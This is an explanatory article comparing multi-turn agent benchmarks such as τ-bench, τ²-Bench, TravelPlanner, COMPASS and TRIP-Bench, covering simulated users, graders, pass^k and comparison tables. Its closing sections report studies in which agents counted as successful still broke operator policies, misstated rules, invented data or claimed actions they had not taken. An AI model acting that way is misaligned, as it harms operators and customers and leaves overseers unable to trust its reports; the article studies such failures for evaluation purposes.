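# What multi-turn agent benchmarks measure: rules, planning, tools and simulated users compared

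## What is a multi-turn agent benchmark made of?

A multi-turn agent benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems that carry out a task for somebody over many steps, such as changing a flight booking or planning a week of travel. The system being tested, called an agent, is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that works on the task by sending messages and calling tools. A tool is a software function, such as one that searches flights or cancels an order, and a tool call is one request to it. Many tests of language models consist of a question and a stored answer, but a test of agents needs something for the agent to act on, somebody for it to act for, and a way to check afterwards whether it did the right thing.

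The parts are easiest to see in customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in two settings, an online shop and an airline. The Greek letter τ (tau) in its name stands for tool, agent and user. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, which neither the agent nor the customer can see directly. The agent has 15 tools: six read from the database, seven write to it, one is a calculator and one transfers the customer to a human. The database tools are Python functions, so the same call on the same data always has the same effect.

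An agent's operator is the business that deploys it, and the operator policy is the set of rules the business gives the agent. Under the shop's policy, the agent must first identify the customer by email address or by name and postcode. Before changing the database, it must list the details of the change and wait for an explicit yes. It may exchange items from a given order only once. The tools enforce some of the policy's rules. For example, a call to exchange an item from an undelivered order returns an error. Other rules exist only as text. The airline's free baggage allowance, for instance, depends on membership tier and cabin, and the agent has to work out for itself how many bags to charge for when it fills in the booking.

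A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer. Its instruction, which is hidden from the agent, describes who the customer is, what they want and sometimes their mood. The simulator writes each message from that instruction and the conversation so far, but isn't shown the agent's tool calls.

The answer key lists the write calls that should have changed the database and any facts the customer should have heard. The grader is the program that checks a finished run against the key. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defined three more terms in an engineering post in January 2026. A task is one test case with its inputs and success conditions, a trial is one attempt at a task, and a transcript is the full record of a trial, including tool calls.

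### One episode, from first message to score

Nora Lind, postcode 60614, is an invented customer of the shop. According to the simulator's instruction, she has received a one-litre steel kettle and would rather have the largest steel kettle in stock. She will pay any price difference from her gift card and wants to know the amount. The answer key for this task contains one write call, which exchanges the one-litre kettle for the 1.5-litre steel model with the gift card as payment method. It also contains one piece of text, "6.50".

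The simulator opens by asking to swap a kettle for a bigger one. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer first, so the agent asks for an email address, or a name and postcode. The simulator gives the name and postcode in its second message. The agent then makes four tool calls in a row. The first looks up Nora's customer number, and the second fetches her profile, which lists one order, a credit card and a gift card with $30 on it. The third fetches the order, which is marked "delivered", so the policy permits an exchange. The fourth fetches the range of kettles: a 1.5-litre steel one at $48.00, a 1.7-litre steel one that is out of stock, and a 1.7-litre glass one at $52.00. Nora paid $41.50 for hers.

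The agent describes the two kettles in stock and asks which she would like. In the third user message, she picks the steel one, names the gift card and asks about the price difference. The agent replies that the difference is $6.50, sets out the whole exchange and mentions that the order allows only one exchange. It then asks whether she wants to include anything else and whether to proceed. In the fourth message, she says yes and that she has nothing to add. The agent then makes its fifth tool call, the only one that changes any data. The function checks the order's status, the stock and the balance on the card, and changes the order's status to "exchange requested". The agent reports the result, and the simulator sends a stop marker that ends the episode.

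The grader then compares the final database with the one that the key's write call would have produced. The two match, so the first part of the score is 1. The grader also finds "6.50" in the agent's messages, so the second part is 1 as well. The score is the product of the two parts, which in τ-bench can only be 1 or 0.

An agent that asked its questions in another order, or looked at other products on the way, would also have scored 1. An agent that swapped in the glass kettle would have scored 0, and so would one that made the correct exchange but never mentioned the $6.50. The instruction specifies the gift card because the simulator might otherwise choose the gift card in one trial and the credit card in the next. The two trials would then end with different databases, and the key could match only one.

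### Two senses of "multi-turn"

A user turn is one message from the user to the agent. Nora's episode had four user turns before the stop marker, and five tool calls. Benchmarks labeled "multi-turn" can have many user turns or many tool calls, and these place different demands on the agent.

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a single written request, with no further input from the user. A typical request is for a three-day trip from Gulfport to Charlotte on a budget of $1,800. The agent searches for flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay, and also for cities when the request names only a state. It saves what it finds with a notebook tool and must produce a day-by-day plan within 30 steps. The human-made reference plans correspond to 7 searches for a three-day trip and 17 for a seven-day one. *TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues,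 2026) calls this design "single-turn, multi-step".

In the other sense of "multi-turn", the user keeps talking, and the later messages reveal part of the task or change it. τ-bench is multi-turn in this way because the agent has to ask Nora to learn that she wants steel. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shop and the airline and adds a telecom help desk, where the user acts as well as talks. When a customer's mobile data has stopped working because the phone is in airplane mode, the agent cannot change the setting itself. It has to ask the user, and the simulator then calls its own tool to turn airplane mode off on a mock device. Barres and colleagues call this dual control, meaning that both the agent and the user can act on the shared environment.

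*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) and TRIP-Bench also test travel planning through conversation. In COMPASS, the agent books trips to US national parks for a simulated user who may hold back some requirements at first. The benchmark's software rewrites the simulator's prompt at every turn so that the next message either discloses another user constraint (a requirement that the plan must meet, such as a budget limit) or comments on the agent's proposal. TRIP-Bench's simulated users add, change and withdraw requirements, return to an earlier version of the plan or ask the agent to merge two plans. A dialogue can reach 15 user turns and more than 150 tool calls.

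The effect of a step limit depends on what counts as a step. Yao and colleagues, like Xie and colleagues, stop a run after 30 steps, but in τ-bench a message to the customer counts as a step, just as a tool call does, so an agent that asks many questions has fewer steps left for looking things up.

| Benchmark | Date | Domain | Tasks | Agent's tools | Who plays the user | What counts as success |
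|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, Xie and colleagues | February 2024 | Trips of 3, 5 or 7 days | 1,225 (1,000 of them the test set) | 6 search tools and a notebook | Nobody; one written request | The plan passes every commonsense check and every user constraint |
| τ-bench, Yao and colleagues | June 2024 | Retail, airline | 115 and 50 | 15 and 13 | GPT-4 | The final database matches the key, and the replies contain the required facts |
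| τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues | June 2025 | Retail, airline, telecom | 115, 50 and 114 | 13, 12 and 13; the telecom user has 30 more | GPT-4.1 | As in τ-bench, or other checks set for each task; in telecom, tests of the final state |
| COMPASS, Qin and colleagues | October 2025 | Trips to US national parks | 281 | 18 | GPT-5 | The plan meets every constraint and ranks near the top by the user's preference |
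| TRIP-Bench, Shen and colleagues | February 2026 | Trips to two or three cities | About 400 | 18 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Strict: no constraint broken. Loose: a feasible plan with a few lesser violations |

The figure of 400 tasks for TRIP-Bench is inferred from its overall scores, which match the averages for 100 easy tasks, 100 medium ones and four hard sets of 50. The retail shop's tool count is two lower in τ²-bench than in τ-bench because the later count covers only tools that read or write the database. It leaves out the calculator and the handover to a human, which the shop still has.

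The last column varies with the task. Nora's exchange has one correct result, but a trip to Charlotte can be planned correctly in many ways. TravelPlanner's grader therefore runs a script that checks the plan against a list of constraints. Each request also has a reference plan, which guarantees that at least one acceptable plan exists. Qin and colleagues compute their answer key by brute force. A program goes through the combinations of hotel, flight and park permit in the database and keeps the feasible ones, meaning those that meet all the user's constraints. It then ranks them by the user's preference, such as the lowest total price. The top-ranked plan is the optimal one, and an agent succeeds if its own plan ranks within a set top percentage. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, the grader tests conditions on the final state, such as whether the customer's phone has service again.

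### Success over repeated trials

One trial per task is weak evidence of how well an agent performs. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same agent can serve Nora well in one trial and badly in the next, even with the same instruction and database. Testers therefore run each task several times and usually combine the results in one of two ways.

The older measure comes from tests of code-writing models. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Yao and colleagues added a counterpart for customer service, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. Suppose a task has had n trials, of which c succeeded, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Then:

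pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The first formula takes the share of all possible sets of k trials that contain only failures and subtracts it from 1. The second gives the share that contain only successes. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. When k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, the success rate. Since k cannot exceed n, pass^8 requires at least eight trials of every task.

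Let the agent attempt Nora's task 8 times and succeed in 6.

The plain success rate is 6/8, or 75%. It estimates how likely a single customer's request is to be handled correctly.

There are C(8, 2) = 28 ways to pick two of the eight trials and C(6, 2) = 15 ways to pick two of the six successful ones, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. This is the chance that two customers with the same request both get what they asked for. For four customers, the chance is C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70, or 21%. An operator who has to treat all customers alike will care more about these two numbers than about the 75% success rate on single trials.

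Pass@2 is the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds. Only one of the 28 pairs consists of the two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. This measure matters when there is a way to check the attempts and discard a bad one, as a programmer can by running tests on two versions of a program. A shop can't do this with Nora's order, because the order has already changed by the time anyone notices a mistake.

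Raising the observed rate of 75% to the power of k gives an estimate that is too high on average. For k = 4 it gives 32%, compared with 21% from the formula. Observed rates scatter around the true rate, and a fourth power stretches that scatter more on the high side than on the low side. For pass@k, Chen and colleagues found that the corresponding shortcut consistently underestimates (here 94% instead of 96% for k = 2). Picking trials without putting them back removes the bias. In Nora's case the chance that four picks are all successes is 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5, which is again 21%.

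Both formulas assume that the n trials are independent attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code-writing agents, describes the mistake of running many checks on one submitted program and entering the number of checks as n, even though the program is only one attempt.

Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^4 and pass@4 scores, depending on how their failures are spread across tasks. For example, two agents might both succeed in 75% of all trials, with eight trials per task. The first succeeds in 6 of 8 trials on every task, while the second always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and never on the rest. The first agent has a pass^4 of 21% and a pass@4 of 100%, because each task has only two failures, so any four trials include a success. For the second agent, both figures are 75%. An operator could give the second agent the tasks it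 always gets right and leave the others to human staff, but couldn't predict which customers the first agent would fail.

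## On which dimensions can these benchmarks be compared?

A success rate depends on what the tasks require, so 50% on one benchmark can be a greater achievement than 70% on another. Researchers who publish a new benchmark usually compare it with others in a table that marks whether each benchmark covers a trait fully, partially or not at all. Shen and colleagues' table for TRIP-Bench covers TravelPlanner, τ-bench, τ²-Bench and COMPASS. Their appendix defines nine traits in five groups: instruction following, planning and reasoning, task complexity, tool complexity, and interaction. It does not define the last column, "Scalable" and "Trainable".

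### The traits in plain words

The two traits under instruction following differ in who gives the instruction. Constraint adherence means obeying the rules in the system prompt, which the operator writes before the conversation starts, such as the rule in Nora's shop that allows only one exchange per order. Preference alignment means doing what the user has asked for and keeping to it as the conversation goes on. If the user's wishes change or conflict, the agent has to notice and resolve the conflict. Despite its name, preference alignment is largely about user constraints and only partly about what makes one acceptable plan better than another.

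Travel papers mostly use "constraint" for what the traveller demands, so the constraint adherence column in Shen and colleagues' comparison is easy to misread. They mark both TravelPlanner and *VitaBench* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which covers food delivery, restaurants and travel bookings, as lacking constraint adherence. A reader who goes by the column's name alone would conclude that neither benchmark tests constraints, yet both contain many user demands. VitaBench deliberately removes operator policies and puts the rules into the tools. For instance, the agent has to fetch an order's details before changing it.

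Whether a requirement counts as a rule also depends on where it is written. TRIP-Bench's system prompt requires a hotel for every night of the trip. TravelPlanner's grader also rejects a plan that lacks accommodation, but Xie and colleagues class this requirement as common sense. The two requirements are much the same, but only TRIP-Bench gets credit for testing a rule. Both are quite different from the rules in τ-bench, which can require an agent to refuse a customer's request.

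Under planning and reasoning, information integration means combining facts about time, place and everyday life into a consistent answer. A museum visit, for example, has to fit the opening hours and the journey from lunch. Goal management means turning a vague wish into a specific goal, by asking or inferring, and balancing competing goals such as cost and time. The result may be the best overall or merely satisfactory, so the definition covers both COMPASS, which ranks feasible plans and tests for one near the top, and TRIP-Bench, which only counts broken constraints.

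Execution complexity, the only trait under task complexity, is the length of the work, which the table gives as a pair of numbers.

Tool appropriateness describes how well the tools are made. Each tool should have a clear job and return short, relevant results, with filters that keep out the rest. The filters in TRIP-Bench's hotel search include price, distance, room type and cancellation policy. Good filters leave the agent with less to read, so a tick in this column doesn't mean a benchmark is harder. Tool interdependency does add difficulty, because one tool call needs the result of another or changes what another can do. For example, Nora's agent needed her customer number before it could fetch her profile.

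Behaviour attributes describe how the simulated user comes across, such as impatient, anxious or fond of detail, and how the user reacts to the agent, such as losing interest after several similar answers. Behavioural diversity is the range of things the user does during the dialogue. Shen and colleagues list nine kinds of behaviour, from adding a request to pointing out a mistake. If a polite customer and a furious one make the same requests in the same order, they have different attributes but don't add to behavioural diversity.

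The undefined last column seems to combine two properties. Shen and colleagues describe a program that generates new tasks together with their checks, which makes a benchmark scalable. They also train agents in the same environment, which makes it trainable. A benchmark could have one property without the other. For example, fifty handwritten tasks with an automatic grader can support any number of training runs, but every run would use the same fifty tasks.

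### Four benchmarks on this scheme

A tick can't show in what way a benchmark has a trait. Going by their own descriptions, the four compare like this:

| Trait | TravelPlanner | τ-bench | τ²-Bench | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint adherence | No operator policy | Written policies for shop and airline | The same, plus a telecom policy | No business policy; the agent must validate the ID of each offer it recommends |
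| Preference alignment | User constraints, all in one request | A request that comes out in conversation | As in τ-bench | Constraints that come out over several turns, and a preference to optimise |
| Information integration | Prices, routes and days of a trip | Customer records, read against the policy | Also the state of the customer's phone | Dates, prices, driving times and permits |
| Goal management | Competing costs, but nobody to ask | Missing details to ask for | Also faults to track down with the customer | Trade-offs towards one stated goal |
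| Tool appropriateness | Plain searches by place, route or date | Mostly look-ups of single records | As in τ-bench | Searches with optional filters |
| Tool interdependency | Weak; most searches stand alone | Strong; calls supply IDs and change data | Also between the agent's tools and the user's | Permit dates limit the choice of flights and hotels |
| Behaviour attributes | No simulated user | A mood in some instructions | Also more or less technical skill, in telecom | Nine conversation styles; trusting or suspicious users |
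| Behavioural diversity | No simulated user | Answers, choices and further requests | Also actions on a phone | New requirements, corrections, calls to double-check |
| Scalability | Program-sampled requests, worded by a language model | Tasks annotated by hand | Telecom tasks assembled by a program | 36 templates with varied dates, places and budgets |

Shen and colleagues' marks broadly fit this picture. Shen and colleagues credit both customer-service benchmarks with constraint adherence and tool interdependency, and TravelPlanner and COMPASS with information integration. However, their table has no column for dual control, which was τ²-Bench's main novelty.

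### What the numbers count

The execution complexity column is headed "Max Tool Calls & Avg Turns", and its entry for TRIP-Bench is [50,150]. Read literally, this means that an average dialogue has 150 turns. These can't be user turns, because TRIP-Bench's dialogues have at most 15. The appendix instead defines the two numbers as the most tool calls within a single reasoning step and the average number of calls over the whole interaction. This definition fits TRIP-Bench a little better, but 150 is still unlikely to be an average, because Shen and colleagues say elsewhere that the hardest dialogues can reach 150 calls.

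The appendix's definition doesn't fit some other rows. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues, is listed as [0,5], but its conversations use no tools, so the 5 can't be a number of tool calls. TravelPlanner is listed as [15,15], but each of its searches takes its own step, so 15 calls can't belong to a single step.

The second number in each pair probably comes from an older table in *VitaBench*. That paper came out in September 2025 from Meituan, the Chinese delivery and travel company where several of TRIP-Bench's authors also work. Its table gives an approximate range of "trajectory turns" for each benchmark. These seem to include every user message, agent message, tool call and tool result, since the paper's sample conversation numbers each one. Four benchmarks with simulated users appear in both tables, including UserBench, whose users express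 their wishes indirectly.

| Benchmark | Trajectory turns in VitaBench's table | Middle of that range | Second number in TRIP-Bench's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserBench | 10–30 | 20 | 20 |
| τ-bench | 30–50 | 40 | 40 |
| τ²-Bench | 30–80 | 55 | 60 |
| VitaBench | 50–100 | 75 | 75 |

The match is too close to be chance, so TRIP-Bench's 150 is most likely also a count of trajectory turns. The count depends heavily on the unit. Nora's episode had 18 trajectory turns before the stop marker, but only four user turns and five tool calls.

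A third table, in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), compares length by the average number of tool calls in the reference solution: 3.0 for τ-bench, 3.2 for τ²-Bench and 6.5 for τ-Emotion-Bench. The last has 580 customer-service and similar tasks in which the simulated users have emotions such as frustration or anxiety. An agent may need more calls than the reference contains, as in Nora's case, where the answer key had one call and her agent made five.

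Singh and colleagues also list turns. Their ranges are identical to VitaBench's for all nine benchmarks that the two tables share, so they evidently took the ranges from VitaBench. Three tables thus appear to rest on one set of rough estimates, and their agreement on the length of a τ-bench task doesn't confirm the figure. The range for τ-Emotion-Bench itself, 4 to 164, looks more like the shortest and longest runs than a typical span, so it isn't comparable with the rows above it.

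Tool counts are also hard to compare, because they are often totals across domains whose tools an agent never has all at once. VitaBench's table and Singh and colleagues' table both list 28 tools for τ-bench and 38 for τ²-Bench. The 28 combines the shop and airline tools, but no agent has both sets. The 38 is a sum over three domains, and it includes only tools that read or write the database and omits the telecom user's tools. τ-Emotion-Bench has 173 tools across ten domains, but the largest set, for telehealth, has 23. VitaBench has only 66, but some of its tasks span several domains and give one agent all 66. Choosing the right tool is harder in those tasks than in τ-Emotion-Bench, even though VitaBench has fewer tools in total.

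### Where the tables disagree

Some disagreements come from opposite views of what a good test is. VitaBench's table has a column for goal ambiguity, which gives credit to VitaBench but not to the two τ benchmarks. Singh and colleagues have a column for goal clarity, which gives credit to the τ benchmarks but not to VitaBench. The two teams agree on which benchmarks have ambiguous goals. VitaBench's team wants to know whether an agent can work out what a vague user means, while Singh and colleagues want a fixed objective so that any change in the score comes from the user's emotions.

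*Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reverses the scoring of another column. Its agents infer a traveller's tastes from past clicks, favourites and bookings, and its table gives credit for a "low interaction burden", meaning that the user has to explain little. It therefore treats a long conversation as a burden on the user. TravelPlanner gets no credit even though its user writes only one message, because that message has to contain every wish.

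The tables contradict each other on whether τ-bench tests user preferences. Shen and colleagues give it no credit for preference alignment, while Singh and colleagues credit it with user preferences. They probably mean different things by preferences. An agent that sent Nora the glass kettle would have failed, so her wishes affect the score. But Shen and colleagues also ask for wishes that shift or clash during the conversation, and Nora's stayed the same throughout. Singh and colleagues don't define their column, and seem to require only that the user has preferences.

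τ²-Bench's users divide the tables in the same way. Shen and colleagues and the *VitaBench* team credit τ²-Bench with behaviour attributes, and their definitions are nearly the same. Singh and colleagues give it nothing in their column for emotion and behaviour. Some of τ²-Bench's telecom customers are less at ease with technology than others, which is an attribute in the broad sense of the first two tables. It isn't an emotion, and Singh and colleagues built their benchmark to vary emotions while the task stays the same.

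Singh and colleagues also mark τ²-Bench as having no automated task generation. That is correct for the retail and airline domains but wrong for telecom, for which Barres and colleagues describe a program that assembles tasks from a set of smaller faults.

Assessments of COMPASS also appear to conflict. Shen and colleagues credit it with preference alignment, but *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives it no credit for implicit preferences. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* introduces TravelBench, a set of 1,100 real requests to a Chinese map service, and defines an implicit preference as one that the user has but the agent can learn only by asking. In one COMPASS task, a hiker bound for Death Valley needs air conditioning and a hotel within 40 km of the park, but mentions neither at first. The simulator brings up such requirements in later turns whether or not the agent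 asks, so both assessments are correct. The assessment of implicit preferences is the relevant one for judging whether an agent asks good questions.

TravelBench also shows that whether a request counts as multi-turn can depend on the agent. Cheng, Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and a Gemini 3 model attempt every solvable request three times each. They labelled a request multi-turn only if the agent asked a follow-up question in all six runs. Models that guess or ask questions more readily would have produced a different split.

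### Every new benchmark has the fullest row

TRIP-Bench is the only benchmark that Shen and colleagues credit with every trait in their table. VitaBench, τ-Emotion-Bench, TravelBench and Behavior2Trip are each also the only benchmark with every trait in their own paper's table, as is TRAJECT-Bench in *TRAJECT-Bench* (2026), which compares tests of tool use on eight traits.

A benchmark paper's comparison table can favor its own benchmark without any dishonesty. A team builds a benchmark to fill a gap in existing tests, and that gap becomes a column in the table. Traits on which the new benchmark would do badly are less likely to get a column. VitaBench lacks operator policies, but its row in its own table is full because the table has no column for them. Shen and colleagues' table includes that column, and VitaBench's row there is incomplete. TravelBench relies on a language model to judge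 most answers, and its table has no column for grading by fixed rules, where TravelPlanner and COMPASS would do better. TRIP-Bench's table has no separate column for finding the best feasible plan, which is the central test in COMPASS.

An empty cell in another paper's comparison table is weak evidence that a benchmark lacks a feature. A full row is even weaker evidence that a benchmark is complete, because the people who filled it in also chose the columns. The column definitions are more useful than the marks, since anyone can compare them with a benchmark's own description.

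### Does COMPASS follow a script?

In COMPASS, Qin and colleagues have a program update the simulator's prompt at every turn, leaving only some parts fixed, such as the user's character. But Shen and colleagues write that COMPASS relies on "fully predefined scripts where the model only renders dialogue style".

In a control experiment in the COMPASS paper, Qin and colleagues recorded the turn at which the user had disclosed every requirement, and found the same distribution for all the agents they tested. The total length of the conversations did vary, because some agents needed more turns after that point to arrive at a suitable trip. Disclosure in COMPASS therefore seems to follow a schedule that the agent can't influence, and to this extent Shen and colleagues are right. They are also right that a program decides the content of each message and leaves the wording to the model. But "fully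 predefined" is wrong, because the user's comments on a proposed trip depend on which trip the agent proposes.

Shen and colleagues also write that VitaBench gives its simulator the whole instruction and lets the model respond freely. This is close to the VitaBench paper's own description, in which the simulator has all the requirements from the start and reveals them gradually, following general rules about style and honesty.

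TRIP-Bench's simulator is more like COMPASS's than the remark about scripts suggests. It too has a program that updates the prompt at every turn, using a graph of possible dialogue moves and a list of the user's current wishes. The main difference is that COMPASS's users can add requirements, correct mistakes and ask for a second check, while TRIP-Bench's users can also take back a request or merge two plans. This justifies a lower mark for COMPASS on behavioural diversity.

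## How do benchmarks test whether an agent follows the operator's rules?

An agent can pass a task without knowing the operator's rules if the customer wants only what the rules allow, as in Nora Lind's kettle exchange. To test whether an agent follows the rules, a benchmark needs either customers who want something forbidden or procedures an agent might skip, along with a grader that can detect violations. Yao and colleagues built τ-bench with this aim, and much of the later work either reuses its shop and airline settings or tries to fix its scoring.

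### The shop's rules and the airline's

In both domains the agent gets the whole policy in its system prompt. The shop's agent must verify the customer's identity, even if the customer volunteers a customer number. It must refuse any request about somebody else's account and give no subjective recommendations. It may make only one tool call at a time and may not send a message in the same step. It may cancel an order only if the order is still pending and the customer no longer needs it or ordered it by mistake.

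The airline's rules are more complicated and harder to guess. A passenger with a basic economy ticket can change cabin but not flights. Anyone can cancel within 24 hours of booking. After that, business passengers can still cancel, but economy passengers can do so only if the airline has cancelled the flight or if they have travel insurance and a health or weather reason. After a cancelled flight, the agent may offer a certificate worth $100 per passenger, but only to silver and gold members, insured customers and business passengers, and only if they complain and ask for compensation. In one sample task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The agent has to refuse, but can then suggest cancelling and booking again.

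*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that τ-bench is designed so that the policy overrides a customer's wishes when the two conflict, which gives every conflict a correct answer. The paper itself studies conflicts between an agent's stored memory of a user and a written procedure, with neither ranked above the other, so it can measure which one an agent tends to follow but not whether the agent's choice is correct.

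### Mei Davis's two requests

Yao and colleagues illustrate their scoring with a shop customer called Mei Davis. The simulator plays her from a hidden instruction. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and she should mention both requests together. If she can have only one, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt, sad and very brief.

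The shop allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so Mei can't have both. Returning the bottle gets her $54.04 back, and the exchange would save $41.64. The correct result is therefore to return the bottle. The answer key contains one write call, with the order number, the bottle's item number and Mei's credit card, and two pieces of text, "54.04" and "41.64". The score, which the paper calls the reward, is:

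r = r_action × r_output

The score is the product of the same two checks as in Nora's episode, one on the final database and one on the agent's messages. An agent that returns the bottle but mentions only the $54.04 fails the message check and scores 1 × 0 = 0. An agent that quotes both amounts and then makes the exchange fails the database check and scores 0 × 1 = 0.

Each instruction must allow only one correct final database, as with Nora's gift card. The team drafted each instruction, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on it, read the conversation and removed ambiguities, repeating this until they found no more. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved. They acknowledge that tuning the tasks with one model's runs may have introduced a bias.

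### What the final database can show

End-state grading, which scores a run by its final database, is objective and takes little effort, but it can't detect a rule violation that doesn't affect that database. Yao and colleagues say that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. Their example is an agent that returns an item without first getting the explicit yes that the policy requires. The final database is the same as if the customer had agreed.

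Other breaches stay hidden because the tools block them. For instance, an agent that tries to exchange an undelivered order gets an error message and can try something else. In the airline tasks, by contrast, the policy given to the agent states twice that the tools do not check whether a flight change or cancellation is allowed.

| Rule | Do the tools block a breach? | Does a breach show in the final database? |
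|---|---|---|
| Exchange only delivered orders | Yes | No, because nothing changes |
| Pay only with a method in the customer's profile | Yes | No, because nothing changes |
| Never change the flights on a basic economy ticket | No | Yes |
| Cancel only under the listed conditions | No | Yes |
| Give compensation only to eligible customers who ask | No | Yes |
| Verify the customer's identity first | No | No |
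| Get an explicit yes before a change | No | No |
| Give no subjective recommendations | No | No |

Only the three rules in the middle of the table affect the score directly, and all three are airline rules. The other rules can still matter indirectly, as in Mei's case. Suppose an agent tries to do both the return and the exchange she wants, although the rules allow only one. If it returns the bottle first, the order's status changes to "return requested", and the exchange function then rejects the order. The database ends up correct, and the agent passes if it has mentioned both amounts. If it starts with the exchange, it fails. Two agents that make the same mistake can therefore get different scores depending on which request they handle first.

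In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case, which they found by reading τ-bench conversations by hand. In their example of a policy violation, an agent tries to exchange an office chair and a pet bed, the same two items as Mei's, after the order no longer counts as delivered. This breaks the policy, but the tool blocks the exchange.

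Some rules don't affect the outcome. *AURA* (2025), a framework for measuring user satisfaction, gives the example of a rule against recommending more than three items at a time. An agent can break this rule in every message and still get the customer what they want, so AURA scores whether the agent follows policy separately from whether it succeeds.

### Taking the policy away

To test how much the policy mattered, Yao and colleagues removed it from the system prompt and reran the tests. GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks, but it fell by about two-thirds on airline tasks, from 33.2% to 10.8%. (The paper's main results give 35.2% for the same agent on airline tasks, which barely changes the comparison.)

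Yao and colleagues suggest this is because the shop's rules are close to common sense, so an agent can often behave correctly without reading them. The tools may also contribute, because they block some breaches, as described above, and their descriptions repeat some of the rules. For example, the description of the exchange function says that an order allows only one return or exchange and that the agent must ask the user to confirm. An agent without the policy could still read those rules, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would do with no rules at all. But the policy document contributed little to the retail score, so a high retail score is weak evidence that an agent follows written rules.

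The airline score is better evidence of rule-following, at least for a capable agent. Without the policy, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell only slightly, from 10.8% to 9.6% at the airline and from 20.0% to 14.5% in the shop. Yao and colleagues conclude that the model couldn't process the complex airline rules even when it had them. So a small drop can mean either that the rules were easy to guess or that the agent never used them.

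The opposite experiment, giving the agent extra help with the rules, supports the same conclusion. Mishra and colleagues had another model write a short checklist of the rules relevant to the customer's latest message before each of GPT-4o's decisions. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 42.4% to 47.2% on the airline tasks but fell from 60.5% to 58.3% on the shop tasks. The evidence is modest, since 4.8 points on 50 airline tasks is between two and three tasks. The agent also received a list of suggested tools and a record of the customer's earlier messages, which may explain part of the gain.

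### Where GPT-4o went wrong

GPT-4o had the highest average score of the twelve models in the original test. Its scores are now out of date, but the reasons for its failures still show what the retail tasks require. Yao and colleagues took one run of each of the 115 retail tasks and read the 40 that failed. Four failed because of typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instruction, which the team corrected, and the other 36 failed because of the agent's mistakes.

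About 20 of the 36 (55%) involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer. In one case, the customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with a mains adapter, and the agent failed to find the only lamp that matched.

In nine cases (25%), the agent made the wrong kind of decision because it had misunderstood or ignored a rule. For example, a customer, Yusuf Rossi, wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The policy tells the agent to collect all the items first because it can make only one exchange, but the agent exchanged one item immediately and then couldn't exchange the other.

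In the last seven (19%), the agent carried out only part of the request. One customer wanted a wrong address corrected in all their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

Only a quarter of the failures in the shop were about rules, which fits the result of removing the policy. But the study examined only failures, so it doesn't show how many of the 75 successful runs broke a rule without affecting the score.

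### Successes that broke the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) also examined successful runs in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three newer models on τ-bench, four times per task, and had GPT-5 read each full transcript together with the policy. A successful run still counted as a success only if it passed six further checks. Two check whether the agent's actions obeyed the policy and whether the agent described the policy truthfully. The other four check whether the agent reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

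| Agent | Retail, τ-bench score | Retail, after the six checks | Airline, τ-bench score | Airline, after the six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the successes under end-state grading failed at least one check. In the shop domain, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking under end-state grading but lower after the checks. The checks reduced consistency even more than success rates. GPT-5's pass^4 in the shop domain, the chance that four attempts at the same task all succeed, fell from 58% to 24%. For the other two models, it fell below 5%.

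Some of these failures involve errors other than disobeying the operator. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and sorted the errors. Actions against the policy and false statements about it together made up 65% of GPT-5's errors, 78% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's and about half of Mistral-Large-3's. Many of Mistral-Large-3's other errors were wrong or invented data, such as miscalculated refunds. The checks also carry equal weight, so an agent fails for misstating a rule in passing as well as for making a forbidden booking.

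The judge was fairly reliable when it reported a problem. Cao and colleagues confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen findings, and 94% to 95% of the airline successes it rejected for each model. They did not report a similar check of the runs the judge passed, so the number of breaches it missed is unknown. GPT-5 also judged its own transcripts in a third of the cases.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, checked agents' compliance with the policy rule by rule. Their program, AgentPex, uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of checkable rules and then to check each transcript for violations. From the τ²-Bench airline policy, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its steps. The team applied it to 424 transcripts from three models. AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs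 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect reward.

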